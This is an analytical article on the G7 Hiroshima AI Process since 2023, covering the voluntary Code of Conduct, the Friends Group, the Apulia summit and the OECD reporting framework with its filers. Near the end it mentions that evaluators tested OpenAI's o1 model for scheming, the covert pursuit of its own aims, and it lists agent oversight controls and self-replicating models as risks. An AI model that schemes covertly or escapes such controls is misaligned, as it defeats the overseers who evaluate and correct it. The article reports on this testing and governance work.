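# The Hiroshima AI Process after 2023: the Friends Group, the Apulia summit and OECD company reporting

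## The 2023 code, the Friends Group and the Apulia summit

The Hiroshima AI Process is an initiative on advanced artificial intelligence that the Group of Seven (G7) began in May 2023, while Japan held the group's yearly presidency. The G7's members are Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, and the European Union also takes part. Its leaders cannot make law together, so they issue statements and rely on their own governments and the next presidency to act on them. For work that continues from year to year, they often turn to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body in Paris that collects data, compares policies and drafts standards, including its 2019 AI Principles.

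The main result of the process is a voluntary Code of Conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems, which the G7 agreed in October 2023. Most work since then has aimed to win support for the code and find out whether organisations follow it. Japan gathered a group of supporting countries, the Friends Group, and later a companion group of companies and other organisations. In 2024, under Italy's presidency, the G7 had the OECD design a reporting framework, made up of a questionnaire and a public website, through which organisations describe how they apply the code.

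### The principles and the code

On 30 October 2023, the G7 leaders welcomed a set of Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct in their *Joint Statement* on the Hiroshima AI Process (2023), and called on developers of advanced AI to commit to the code. The two documents have the same eleven headings. The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has a short explanation under each heading, while the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* has longer, more practical ones. Both cover the most advanced AI systems, including generative AI and foundation models, which are large models that developers can adapt to many tasks.

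In brief, the code's eleven actions are to:

1. identify, evaluate and reduce risks throughout a system's life, including before release;
2. find and deal with vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after release;
3. publish what a system can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate;
4. share information and report incidents to other developers, governments, civil society and academia;
5. adopt and disclose policies for governance and risk management;
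6. invest in physical security, cybersecurity and protection against insiders;
7. help users recognise AI-generated content, for example through watermarks, where this is technically feasible;
8. give priority to research on societal, safety and security risks;
9. give priority to AI for problems such as the climate crisis, global health and education;
10. help to develop international technical standards, and use them where appropriate;
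11. manage input data properly and protect personal data and intellectual property.

The code's extra detail matters most under action 1. In the principles, the G7 recommends only testing by several methods, such as red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. In the code, it adds a list of dangers that developers should test for, including help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a single event that sets off a chain reaction across a city or field of activity. Under action 3, likewise, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, with details of its safety evaluations and the results of red teaming.

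The G7 calls the code "voluntary guidance", attaches no penalty to ignoring it, and lets each jurisdiction implement the actions in its own way. Many of the actions are qualified by "as appropriate" or "where feasible". The G7 also presented the code as a stopgap, for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". Analysts at the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that tracks the G7's commitments, found the binding language relatively weak and pointed out that the G7 had committed no money to safety research and had not specified which security controls it wanted. The last criticism is a little unfair, because action 6 says developers should restrict access to model weights (the numerical values that make up a trained model), run a programme to detect insider threats and review their defences regularly. But the G7 set no level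 of security against which an outsider could measure a company.

No "monitoring tools and mechanisms" existed in October 2023 to help organisations stay accountable, but the G7 promised in the code's preamble to work with the OECD and others on proposals for them.

### The Friends Group

Japan's then prime minister, Kishida Fumio, launched the Friends Group on 2 May 2024 at the OECD in Paris, during the organisation's annual ministerial meeting. According to Newsday (2024), he announced that 49 countries and regions had signed up but did not name them. He said the members would work to put the principles and the code into practice and cooperate so that people everywhere could benefit from safe AI.

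Joining the Friends Group commits a country to very little. Japan's government describes the group as a voluntary framework of countries that support the "spirit" of the process, and its announcements mention no duty to pass laws, file reports or pay dues. Explaining Australia's membership, the country's Department of Industry, Science and Resources called the framework a voluntary set of principles consistent with existing Australian policy. The Code of Conduct is addressed to organisations that develop AI, so a government can declare its support without taking on any of the eleven actions or committing the companies on its territory to them.

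The group grew steadily because the threshold for joining was so low. The *News & Updates* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists six more members in 2024: Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia and Viet Nam. Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt joined in 2025, according to the ministry's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025).

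| Date | Friends Group | Partners' Community |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 countries and regions | not yet founded |
| February 2025 | 55 countries and regions | 16 organisations |
| October 2025 | 57 countries and one region | 26 organisations |
| March 2026 | 66 countries and regions | 38 organisations |

The "one region" is the European Union. All 27 of its member states had also joined by October 2025, so the EU and its members made up nearly half of the list. The list also included India and eight Southeast Asian countries, but only three African countries (Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria). China and Brazil were not on it. In May 2026, the G7's digital ministers welcomed further growth in membership among developing countries, but gave no newer figure than the 66 reported in March.

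The Partners' Community, the Friends Group's counterpart for non-governmental bodies, began in February 2025. In its *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* (2025), the ministry said the community's main purposes were to help member governments apply the ideas of the process and to bring more AI companies into the reporting framework. Twelve of the sixteen founding members were companies, seven of them Japanese (Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank) and five American (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce). The other four were the OECD, the World Bank, Japan's development agency JICA and SaferAI, a European non-profit that works on AI risk management. Ten more organisations had joined by October 2025, including Anthropic, Adobe, the World Economic Forum and the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group. CAIDP's web page *Hiroshima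 AI Process* lists IBM, Hitachi, Infosys and the Canadian research institute Mila among the members in 2026.

### Two meetings in Tokyo and an action plan

The Friends Group has met in person twice, both times at the same Tokyo hotel. The first meeting, on 27 and 28 February 2025, was largely an exchange of information. Officials presented their countries' AI policies, experts and international organisations gave talks, and the participants visited NEC and a government research institute. In its report on the closing ceremony, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) described the process as moving from forming global AI governance to implementing it, but the meeting's one concrete result was the launch of the Partners' Community.

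Japan co-hosted the second meeting with the OECD and the World Bank on 15 and 16 March 2026. The attendance figures in the ministry's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group* (2026) give some idea of how active the membership is. Of the 66 members, 34 attended, nine of them represented by someone of ministerial rank. Attendance was higher among partner organisations, with 32 of 38 taking part. Brazil attended as an observer. The OECD announced a pilot for a revision of the reporting framework, and the World Bank announced an "AI Academy" to train people in developing countries. On the second day, participants split into four rooms for about three hours of discussion, after which the hosts announced the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Action Plan 2026.

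The plan covers the following year and is again voluntary. The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) divided it into AI governance and "social deployment", meaning the use of AI in the economy and in public services. The governance part includes workshops on the OECD's principles and the reporting framework, seminars and websites for sharing experience, and studies of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other sets of rules. The deployment part includes collections of use cases, the World Bank's courses in Japan, and programmes for students and young specialists. The plan lists the governments or organisations that volunteered to lead each item.

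An annex describes the individual projects, and they vary a good deal. Some are new joint work:

- Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, will work with Japan on comparing the Code of Conduct with the guide to AI governance of the Southeast Asian association ASEAN. It also offers a workshop on the performance and safety of chatbots and a session on the risks of AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with tools and limited human direction.
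- Thailand's foreign ministry will co-host a workshop with the OECD, Britain and Japan to test a prototype toolkit for AI policy with Southeast Asian governments.
- SaferAI planned a workshop in the first half of 2026 on risk modelling, the attempt to work out how the most advanced systems could cause large-scale harm and how likely that is.
- Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea, will compare the reporting framework with the rules that schools already follow, and plans a working paper.

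Other entries are closer to descriptions of what a company already does. Anthropic lists its existing website of safety documents and its reports on AI adoption. Autodesk, which makes design software, lists more than 40 "transparency cards" it had already published. The United Nations Development Programme, by contrast, intends to mobilise 10 billion dollars and help create 40 million jobs by 2035, though little of that seems likely to depend on the Friends Group.

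Only four member governments (Japan, Singapore, Thailand and Egypt) are listed as project leaders, and the annex has no entry from Egypt. The plan includes no common budget and no procedure for checking afterwards who did what. Besides holding meetings and adding members, the group has produced this plan, the partner network and a few workshops and training schemes. A few of the promises are easy to check. For example, CAIDP promised to build a resource page on the process, and the page is online with figures from as late as May 2026. For most of the other projects, the year has not yet ended.

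### Trento, Apulia and Cernobbio

While Japan recruited supporters, Italy took up the work on the promised monitoring tools. During Italy's 2024 G7 presidency, ministers addressed the code in two texts and the leaders addressed it in one.

The ministers for industry and technology met first, in March, and devoted an annex of their Trento declaration to the process. In wording quoted by CAIDP, they undertook to develop "appropriate tools and mechanisms for monitoring the application of the Code of Conduct". The monitoring would cover only organisations that had voluntarily committed to the code, and this is still the case. The G7's working group then called on the OECD to work out the mechanism, according to *G7 Digital & Tech Working Group Finalizes Reporting Framework for Advanced AI Systems*, by Italy's Department for Digital Transformation.

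Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, hosted the leaders at a resort in Apulia from 13 to 15 June. Pope Francis, the first pope to attend a G7 summit, opened their discussion of AI by speaking about its benefits, its dangers and the need for ethical principles to guide it, according to Kirton (2024), in *The Apulia Summit's Strong Performance*.

The passage on the Hiroshima AI Process in the G7 leaders' communiqué is four sentences long, about 120 words. The leaders welcomed the support of countries and organisations outside the G7, "as demonstrated by its Friends Group", and their ministers' efforts to advance the process, including a reporting framework for monitoring the code. They looked forward to a pilot of that framework before the ministers met again in October. They also said they would "work towards developing a brand" to identify organisations that voluntarily take part in the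 framework and implement it. The preamble, which summarises the leaders' decisions, uses firmer wording and gives the brand a slightly different purpose. It says the leaders "will" develop a brand "to support the implementation" of the code.

On a strict reading, the brand was the only new thing the leaders promised for the process at Apulia, and they set no date for it. It later became the HAIP Brand, an OECD listing of organisations that commit to the code and complete a report. On the reporting framework, the leaders welcomed work that was already under way. The Italian department's later account that they "reaffirmed their commitment" to developing the framework fairly describes the politics, but it is stronger than the leaders' own wording. The summit added political weight and a pilot with a ministerial meeting as its target.

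The leaders wrote more about work, with a paragraph of about 200 words on jobs, skills and workers' rights. In it they promised an action plan on the use of AI at work and asked their labour ministers to draft it. By Kirton's count, the whole section on AI, science, technology and innovation has 1,389 words, 7 per cent of the 19,795-word communiqué, and contains 21 commitments on AI. The Hiroshima sentences take up less than a tenth of the section. The rest covers, among other things, a toolkit for AI in the public sector, cooperation between national AI institutes, small businesses, competition, an Italian-sponsored "AI Hub" for developing countries, the military use of AI and the independence of judges whose courts use it. It also covers semiconductors, undersea cables, quantum technology and space debris.

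The OECD ran the pilot with companies and organisations over the summer. The digital ministers discussed its findings at Cernobbio on 15 October and agreed to continue the work, aiming to advance the framework by the end of the year. The G7 settled the final version in December 2024, and the OECD opened the framework to companies on 7 February 2025. This was about eleven months after the request at Trento, which is quick for a body that works by consensus.

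### Canada and France

Canada took over the G7 presidency in 2025 and shifted the emphasis to AI adoption. The leaders' statement on AI from the Kananaskis summit in June is mainly about increasing the use of AI in government and in small and medium-sized businesses. In it, the leaders presented the process as a way to build customers' and companies' trust in the technology. In an annex, the AI Adoption Roadmap, they said they would "leverage the outcomes" of the process for this purpose, publish a toolkit for organisations that deploy AI and raise awareness of the OECD's reporting framework. They also named the Friends Group as one of several initiatives through which they would work with developing countries. About two weeks earlier, CAIDP had urged them to turn the voluntary principles into enforceable law, arguing that voluntary commitments give people's rights no legal protection, but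 the leaders did not take this up.

In Montréal that December, the digital ministers of the G7 (2025) recognised the framework's role in "reinforcing accountability" and noted the interest in its continued uptake. They also encouraged the OECD to write guidance that would help users and others "easily understand the published reports". The framework is meant to provide transparency, but the ministers evidently thought that outsiders needed help to read the reports.

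During France's presidency in 2026, the process received its warmest ministerial endorsement so far, but the leaders' summit passed it over. The digital ministers of the G7 (2026) met in Paris on 29 May, one day after the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework. They commended the revision and called the framework "a key multi-stakeholder platform" for bringing approaches to AI risk assessment closer together. They also reported much broader participation by companies, welcomed the Friends Group, the Partners' Community and the Action Plan, and announced talks with the OECD and an international network of AI evaluation bodies on making risk assessments easier to compare.

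The leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and issued nine documents. The one most relevant to AI is the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026). In its single paragraph on AI, the leaders asked finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of the most advanced models, and asked the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information about these models. They did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process there or in their *Leaders' declaration on mutually beneficial international partnerships* (2026), where they might have mentioned the Friends Group. The process is also not among the institutions that Kirton (2026), in *The G7 Evian Summit's Strong Performance*, found across the nine documents.

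This may not mean much, because the Evian documents are less than half as long as the Apulia communiqué and the ministers had endorsed the process less than three weeks before. The leaders' attention had also shifted. As Bitter (2026) recounts in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, the US government had ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend two of its most advanced models on national security grounds, and Anthropic shut them down worldwide. At Evian the leaders met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other AI companies and discussed access to such models and the threats they might pose. The voluntary code deals with risk management and public reporting and does not determine who may use an American model.

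At the working lunch on AI on the last day, Prime Minister Takaichi Sanae told the other leaders that Japan had used the Hiroshima AI Process to lead international discussions on "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. The G7 presidency passes to the United States in 2027.

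## How the OECD reporting framework works

An organisation that uses the OECD reporting framework vouches for its own answers, and the OECD publishes them in full without checking their accuracy. The questionnaire has had two versions, and the rules around it have hardly changed.

### The 2024 pilot

The OECD's page *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* lists 17 organisations that sat on a task force to advise on the framework. Fourteen were companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, NEC and OpenAI, which means many likely respondents helped shape the questions. The other three were a German AI research centre, France's national metrology laboratory and SaferAI.

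The OECD tested a draft of the framework with 20 organisations from ten countries in the summer of 2024. The pilot ended on 6 September, but sources give different start dates. The Italian presidency's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024) gives 9 July. The OECD, which ran the pilot, gives 19 July in its announcement, on the sign-up page *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* and in its findings, *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024). The OECD's date is almost certainly right, and 9 July looks like a misprint.

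The participants ranged from large technology companies to start-ups, universities and firms that audit AI systems. None came from France or from Italy itself. The OECD kept their answers confidential to encourage candour and published only a summary of their feedback. They liked the draft's broad coverage and its close fit with the Code of Conduct, and most of their complaints were practical:

- Fourteen organisations asked the OECD to merge repetitive questions.
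- Thirteen wanted more flexible formatting, such as bullet points and hyperlinks.
- Twelve wanted clearer instructions, with word limits and examples.
- Nine asked for explanations of key terms, including "advanced AI systems", "unreasonable risks" and "significant incidents".
- Six wanted a closer fit with other voluntary schemes, such as the Frontier AI Safety Commitments.
- Six wanted to know how the OECD would use and share their answers, and four of them worried about disclosing commercially sensitive information.

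Version 1 met only some of these requests. The OECD built an interactive online form, accepted links to supporting documents and told organisations to leave out confidential material. But it set no page limits, as Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) point out in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, a review from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy & Technology. The first question still used the term "unreasonable risks" without a definition. Some questions still overlapped, including two neighbouring ones about how an organisation shares information on incidents.

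### The questionnaire

Version 1 opened on 7 February 2025. The OECD set 15 April as the deadline for the first reports and has accepted reports at any time since. It estimated that the form would take three to four hours, "depending on the availability of information and internal coordination". This allows about five or six minutes for each of the 39 questions, which seems optimistic for a large company whose legal, security and research departments all have to contribute. The OECD also supplied a Word copy of the form for reporting organisations to circulate internally.

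The questions fall into seven themes, and the OECD lists the actions in the code that each theme relates to. Version 2.0 has the same themes and links to the code but fewer numbered questions.

| Theme | Actions in the code | Questions in version 1 | Questions in version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification and evaluation | 1, 4, 6, 10 | 8 | 6 |
| Risk management and information security | 1, 2, 4, 6, 10, 11 | 8 | 8 |
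| Transparency reporting | 3, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 5 | 6 |
| Governance and incident management | 2, 4, 5, 10, 11 | 8 | 5 |
| Content authentication and provenance | 7, 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Research and investment in safety | 1, 7, 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Human and global interests | 9 | 4 | 2 |

Version 1 of the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* does not link individual questions to individual actions in the code, but the match is usually obvious. "Does your organization have an insider threat detection program?" belongs with action 6, on security. "How often are such reports usually updated?" concerns an organisation's public documents on what its systems can and cannot do, so it belongs with action 3. A question about labels and watermarks covers action 7.

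Nearly all the questions are open-ended, so an organisation could answer in a sentence or in several pages. The only yes-or-no question in the Word copy is whether the organisation uses incident reports to help identify risks. Some others combine several questions in one box. For instance, the one on metrics for evaluating risk also covers who can report a vulnerability and whether the organisation rewards people who do.

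### Checks, publication and the HAIP Brand

To file a report, an organisation must be based in a jurisdiction that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI (an intergovernmental initiative now joined to the OECD's own work on AI), or that adheres to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, which contains its AI Principles. The organisation must answer every question and attest that the information is accurate and true to the best of its knowledge when it submits the report.

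The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, then check that the submitting organisation is in an eligible jurisdiction, that it has answered all the questions and that its links work. The Secretariat "will not assess or verify the substance of submissions". The completeness check is also easy to pass, because "not applicable" counts as an answer. Bogen and colleagues found that the OECD published a report in which the Canadian firm TELUS Digital had marked several sections "not applicable", saying that it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

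The OECD publishes reports in full. Its current site warns that it does not "review, screen, verify, or redact" them beforehand, so companies are responsible for leaving out trade secrets. The rules also allow the OECD to request supporting information that stays private, but they give no purpose for such a request, and it is hard to see one if nobody verifies the answers.

The OECD lists an organisation under the HAIP Brand by displaying its name, logo and report alongside a symbol that includes a pink cherry blossom, in honour of Japan's 2023 presidency. The OECD expressly states that a listing is not an endorsement of the organisation's practices or AI systems, or a certification that it complies with the code. In effect, the brand shows customers that a report exists and that the company stands behind it.

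### Renewal and delisting

The rules require an organisation to complete the questionnaire at least every 12 months, but the OECD has used softer wording in its press releases. It said organisations were "welcome to update their reports annually" when announcing version 1, and the OECD (2026) "invited" them to do so when announcing version 2.0.

The OECD may remove an organisation from the HAIP Brand page on any of four grounds:

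- The organisation turns out not to be based in an eligible jurisdiction.
- It has not completed the questionnaire for more than a year.
- It misses the deadline for an additional submission that the OECD has requested.
- It has acted in a way that is out of line with its report, or has given information that was not accurate and true to the best of its knowledge.

Only the ground about conduct and accuracy bears on whether a report can be trusted, and it is by far the hardest to use. The OECD can establish the other grounds from its own files, but somebody would have to investigate a company to show that it acted inconsistently with its report. The published rules include no complaints procedure, investigator or standard of proof. The company's conduct is also judged against its own report, not the code, so a company that reported very little would have very little to contradict.

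There is no sign that the OECD has delisted any organisation. On 30 November 2026 its public list still showed all 25 reports from 2025 and did not mark which had lapsed. Nine of them came from organisations that had not filed again: ABEJA, ai21, Amazon, KYP.ai, Milestone, Preferred Networks, SoftBank, TELUS Digital and West Lake, an American research and education service. All nine were more than a year old, although TELUS Digital's parent company, TELUS, had filed a new report.

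Of the 16 organisations that renewed, only Hitachi and Infosys did so within the 12-month limit. The other 14, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had first reported between February and April 2025 and did not file again until June 2026 or later. By the end of May 2026, the OECD could have delisted 20 of the original 25 organisations for missing the limit. However, it had given them a good reason to wait by announcing in March 2026, on its page *Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*, that version 2.0 would "be available shortly". Few companies would have wanted to complete the old form a few weeks before the new one came out. It will be clearer whether organisations follow the renewal rule in the summer of 2027, when the first reports under version 2.0 are due for renewal.

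### The 13 excluded countries

Membership of the Friends Group is not one of the three conditions for filing. In January 2026, Bogen and colleagues pointed out that the conditions excluded organisations from 13 of the group's countries: Brunei, Bulgaria, Cambodia, Croatia, Cyprus, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Nigeria, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. These made up more than a fifth of the group's member countries at the time. The exclusion most affected the developing countries that Japan had worked to recruit. Singapore was the only one of the group's eight Southeast Asian members to qualify, and Egypt was the only one of its three African members.

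Companies from Bulgaria, Croatia and Cyprus may qualify because their countries belong to the European Union, which adheres to the OECD's Recommendation as a body, but Bogen and colleagues were unsure whether this is enough. Companies from the other ten countries are clearly excluded, though those from Indonesia and Thailand would qualify if their countries' applications to join the OECD succeed. Bogen and colleagues recommended opening the framework to every Friends Group country.

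Version 2.0 does not appear to have done this. The OECD kept the jurisdiction test in the questions and answers on the site after the launch, *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, and its announcement of the new version mentioned no wider list of countries. At the end of November 2026, the public list had no reports from organisations in any of the 13 countries. That is weak evidence by itself, since most eligible countries have no reports either. Taken together, though, the evidence suggests that the OECD widened the framework to more kinds of organisation but not to more countries. A government can still make its own companies eligible by adhering to the Recommendation.

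### Version 2.0

The OECD revised the questionnaire after a second pilot, with organisations from seven countries, and launched version 2.0 in Paris on 28 May 2026. It wanted a form that was simpler, especially for small and medium-sized firms, and that distinguished between organisations by what they do with AI (OECD, 2026). Bogen and colleagues had called for much the same changes four months earlier, including a mix of structured and open questions.

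The first question in the questionnaire is a good example of the change.

| | Version 1 | Version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | How the organisation defines or classifies "different types of risks related to AI, such as unreasonable risks" | How the organisation defines or classifies different types of AI risk |
| Form of answer | One open text box | Five boxes to tick: its own classification of risks, extra safeguards once a system reaches a dangerous level of capability, outside frameworks, consultation with outsiders, or "other" |
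| Follow-up | None | A written answer on the thresholds at which severe risks "may be considered 'unreasonable'" |

OECD staff explain in *Inside AI risk management* (November 2026) that the ticks can be counted to show how many organisations report a practice, while the text gives some idea of how they carry it out. However, a list of ready-made answers shows a company what a good answer looks like, and the ticks are self-reported, just as the earlier paragraphs were. The follow-up also leaves respondents to define "unreasonable", nearly two years after nine pilot participants asked for an explanation of the term. The OECD suggests that thresholds might depend on what a system can do or on how severe the harm would be. A company with no formal thresholds may describe its general decision process instead.

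At the start of the form, an organisation states whether it is a model developer, an application developer, a deployer or something else, and it may tick more than one. Every organisation gets the same questionnaire, with symbols showing which questions the OECD recommends for each role. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* marks 30 of the 31 numbered questions for model developers, 30 for application developers and 22 for deployers. Only the question on the sources of training data is meant mainly for model developers. Deployers can skip questions on topics such as secure testing and rewards for people who report flaws.

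**AI agents.** Version 1 had no question on agents. In version 2.0, organisations state whether they develop or deploy them and, if so, which controls they apply. The options include limits on the tools and resources an agent can use, human approval for sensitive actions, monitoring, and logs of what the agent did. An organisation can also tick "Not currently implemented". Other parts of the form have boxes for assessing how several agents interact, interrupting an agent mid-task, and telling users when a system is acting on their behalf. *Governing agentic AI* (December 2026), a paper by OECD staff, counts 26 organisations that build or deploy agents among the first 31 to report under version 2.0.

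**Severe and systemic risks.** One question in version 1 already covered cooperation with others to reduce systemic risks, which the OECD now describes as having "broad and potentially cascading socio-economic impacts". The larger change is that companies can now report safeguards that take effect when a model becomes capable of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, mounting cyberattacks or acting with dangerous autonomy. They can also report whether government AI safety institutes take part in their red teaming.

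A small firm can now tick boxes where it once had to write answers, skip the stages of a system's life that it plays no part in, and state that a supplier handles its cybersecurity under contract. Small firms do not get a shorter form, although Bogen and colleagues had suggested a "HAIP-lite" for organisations with limited capacity. The drop from 39 questions to 31 makes the new version look shorter than it is, because the 31 have more than 40 lettered follow-ups, many of which need a written answer.

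Other changes have had less publicity. Some questions in version 1 referred to "harmful bias", discrimination and disinformation. In version 2.0 the OECD uses milder terms, such as "fairness", "differential outcomes across user groups" and "information integrity", and it no longer mentions the UN Sustainable Development Goals. The list of copyright safeguards includes AI training that makes "a non-consumptive use of any underlying data", which is closer to a legal argument for training on other people's work than to a safeguard for its owners.

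The OECD also partly met the pilot participants' request for a better fit with other schemes. It refers to the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul, and it used commitments made in New Delhi as the source for new questions on languages and usage data. *Bridging frameworks* (September 2026), an article by Charbel-Raphael Ségerie and Jonathan Salter on the OECD's site, reports a comparison by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, which found that 80 per cent of the questions concern matters also covered by the EU's AI Act or its code of practice for general-purpose AI. Of these, 58 per cent match the EU requirements strongly or partly, a little under half of the whole questionnaire. A company can therefore reuse much of its evidence, but the OECD states that a report does not amount to compliance with any other framework.

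Advice for new participants is still based largely on version 1 of the reporting form. In June 2026 Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a guide in Japanese, *広島AIプロセス「報告枠組み」参加に向けた手引き*. It gives advice on each question, drawn from the reports filed under version 1. The guide came out within weeks of version 2.0, and the ministry warned readers that some questions and the format of the answers had changed. The OECD will include the reports it receives by 15 January 2027 in its next analysis.

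## Which organisations filed reports and what they said

The OECD's public list shows that 44 organisations had filed 60 reports by 30 November 2026: 25 under version 1 of the questionnaire in 2025 and 35 under version 2.0 in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI filed in both years. No reports had come from Meta, xAI, Mistral AI or any Chinese developer.

### The first 25 reports

When the OECD opened the framework on 7 February 2025, thirteen companies had promised to take part. According to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*, they were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Salesforce from the United States, and Fujitsu, KDDI, NEC, NTT, Preferred Networks, Rakuten and SoftBank from Japan. Reports from twelve of them were on the OECD's site by 23 April, eight days after the deadline, and Amazon's followed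 on 31 October.

The first round had 19 participants, whom the OECD named in *A milestone in international AI transparency*. Besides the twelve punctual pledgers, they were:

- AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer of language models
- Data Privacy and AI, a German consultancy
- Fayston Preparatory School, in South Korea
- KYP.ai, a German software company
- MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees
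- TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company
- West Lake, the American research and education service

The tiny MGOIT filed first, with a report dated 15 February. Six more organisations filed later in 2025: TELUS Digital, the Danish video software company Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, the Japanese AI company ABEJA and the Indian IT company Infosys.

Published totals for version 1 differ mainly because the number kept rising.

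| Reports | Date reached | Latest additions | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 18 April 2025 | Google, KDDI | Dates on the OECD's public list |
| 19 | 23 April 2025 | Fujitsu, Rakuten | The OECD's announcement of the first round |
| 20 | 28 May 2025 | TELUS Digital | The OECD's analysis of September 2025 |
| 24 | 18 November 2025 | Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi, ABEJA | Bogen and colleagues |
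| 25 | 29 December 2025 | Infosys | The OECD's account of November 2026 |

In *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a web page about version 2.0, the OECD describes its 2025 analysis as covering all 25 reports. The analysis covered only 20, because the other five organisations, including Amazon and Hitachi, filed after it came out.

Bogen and colleagues looked at the country and size of the 24 organisations that had filed reports by late November 2025. Nine were Japanese and seven American, together two-thirds of the total. Eighteen had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. None had between 10 and 49, which helps to explain why the OECD wanted version 2.0 to be easier for smaller firms.

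### Pledges and filings under version 2.0

The second round of pledges was much larger than the first, but a much smaller share of the organisations has followed through. When the OECD launched version 2.0 in May 2026, it named more than 50 organisations that had pledged to complete the new form. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications put the number at 57. The list included Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, and large European companies such as Capgemini and Zalando. It also included dozens of small French technology firms, probably because France held the G7 presidency and the launch took place in Paris.

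Between June and September, 31 organisations filed reports, though only about 20 of them had pledged to do so. Four more filed in November without having pledged: By My Side Labs (South Korea), Cognisant (Japan), Odysai (France) and SUHUL (United States). At the end of November, nearly two-thirds of the pledges were still unfulfilled.

These organisations have not necessarily broken their pledges. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September 2026 if they were to count towards its next analysis, but it has since moved that date to 15 January 2027. Many of the pledgers are also small firms without a compliance department, which may explain the delay, whereas those of 2025 were nearly all large companies. Size does not explain the delay at Amazon or SoftBank, which are among five organisations that filed in 2025, pledged to file again and had not done so by the end of November. The others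 are ABEJA, KYP.ai and Preferred Networks.

At least ten of the 31 organisations that filed reports, including Anthropic, Hitachi and NTT, were not on the list of organisations that had made pledges.

Sixteen of the 31 organisations had filed before, and the 15 new ones considerably broadened the range of businesses. The newcomers include the freelance marketplace Malt, the legal research company Jus Mundi, the advertising technology company Criteo, the health technology companies League and Ubie, and RATP, which runs much of the public transport in Paris. Cohere, from Canada, is the best-known model developer among them.

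| Country | Filers by late November 2025 | Filers from June to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 7 |
| United States | 7 | 6 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| France | 0 | 9 |
| South Korea | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| India | 0 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **24** | **31** |

Without France's nine filers, the total would have fallen between the two columns. No organisation from Britain or Italy has filed, although both countries belong to the G7 and Italy held its presidency while the OECD was designing the framework.

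### The missing developers

Meta and Mistral AI sat on the task force that advised the OECD on the questionnaire. Mistral pledged in May 2026 but had not filed a report by the end of November. Neither Meta nor xAI, the developer of the Grok models, was on either list of pledges.

Chinese companies could not file from China even if they wanted to, because the country meets none of the three conditions for eligibility.

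Amazon's only report has lapsed. Readers can use the framework to compare the current practices of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Cohere, but need other sources for the remaining leading developers.

### One question, three answers

In the first theme of version 1, the OECD asked each organisation how it tests a model or system, for example by red teaming, before deciding that it is ready to leave the development stage. The question and the blank answer box would have been the same for a leading AI developer, a telecoms company and a one-person consultancy.

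OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the company used both people and automated systems to attack its models, with help from a standing network of outside experts. Before releasing GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI gave more than 100 external testers access to successive versions of the model over several months. The testers came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. The report also names outside bodies that tested OpenAI's models, including the American and British AI safety institutes. Two independent evaluators tested its o1 model. Apollo looked for scheming, meaning covert pursuit of the model's own aims, and METR assessed how well the model could act autonomously and do AI research. The report links to the results OpenAI published.

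The answer is specific enough for an outsider to check parts of it, but it gives less detail about what result would keep a model from being released. OpenAI had explained in its first answer that a model rated "High" for a dangerous capability needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated "Critical" needs them before further development.

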